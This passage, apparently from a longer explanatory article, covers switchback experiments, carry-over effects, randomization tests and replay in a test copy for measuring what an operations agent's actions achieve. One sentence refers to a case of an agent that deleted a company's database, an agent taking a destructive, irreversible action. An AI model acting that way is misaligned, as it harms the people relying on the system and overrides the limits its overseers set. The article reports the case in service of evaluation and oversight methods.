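A switchback experiment measures that larger effect. The operator divides time into blocks and randomly assigns each block to the agent or to a simple fallback rule. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to dairy studies from 1938 and 1941 that alternated the diets of the same cows. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits William Cochran with the first formal discussion of carry-over, in 1939.

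Carry-over remains a problem just after each switch. If the agent has left spare servers running, the site stays fast for a while under the fallback rule, and the agent looks less useful than it is. Hu and Wager studied systems whose memory of past actions fades exponentially. In an ordinary switchback on such a system, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, instead of four times as long at a square-root rate. Discarding the readings just after each switch nearly restores the square-root rate.

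Long blocks reduce carry-over but leave few random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which contain only 20 independent assignments. If an effect may outlast a block, the paper's test merges neighbouring blocks and uses only the merged sections in which every block had the same setting. Merging the 20 blocks in pairs would give ten sections, about five of them usable. Five sections allow 32 possible reassignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 6.3%, and the test could not reach the 5% level however large the effect.

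Liu and Zhong also test how long carry-over lasts. They try longer and longer durations until the data no longer contradict the assumption that the effect has ended. This gives a minimum duration, since a weak remaining effect could go undetected. An operator could use a similar pilot run to choose the block length.

### The risk of live tests, and replay in a copy

Blocking a useful action harms the system a little, and 200 blocked actions could cause 200 slow periods. The operator can limit the damage by never blocking an action when the site is already slow. Actions at those times are then allowed with probability 1, so they drop out of the comparison and the result applies only to calmer periods. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) offers an analysis that remains valid when the operator checks the results continually and stops early if the harm becomes clear. Nobody should randomise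 the actions that worry an operator most, such as deleting data, on a live system.

Replaying events in a copy of the system avoids the danger. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can rewind a run, change one element and continue with the same random seed. An operator with a test copy of a website could feed it recorded traffic twice, once with the agent's action and once without. This works for destructive commands and for actions that happen only once. In the case of the agent that deleted a company's database, a copy could also have shown how much data would have survived if the backups had been stored elsewhere.

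Comparing two runs that use the same random seed can reveal effects that averages miss. For example, if one input to an XOR is a fair coin toss, changing the other input doesn't change the average output. But as LuValle and colleagues point out, it always changes the output if both runs use the same toss.

Replay can mislead because the copy may not respond as the live system would. Recorded requests arrive at the same times whatever the site does, while real visitors retry or leave when it is slow. The copy also lacks the other customers who share the live site's disks. An operator can check the copy by repeating in it some of the low-risk actions already randomised on the live system. If the effects agree, the operator has more reason to trust the copy's results for dangerous actions.
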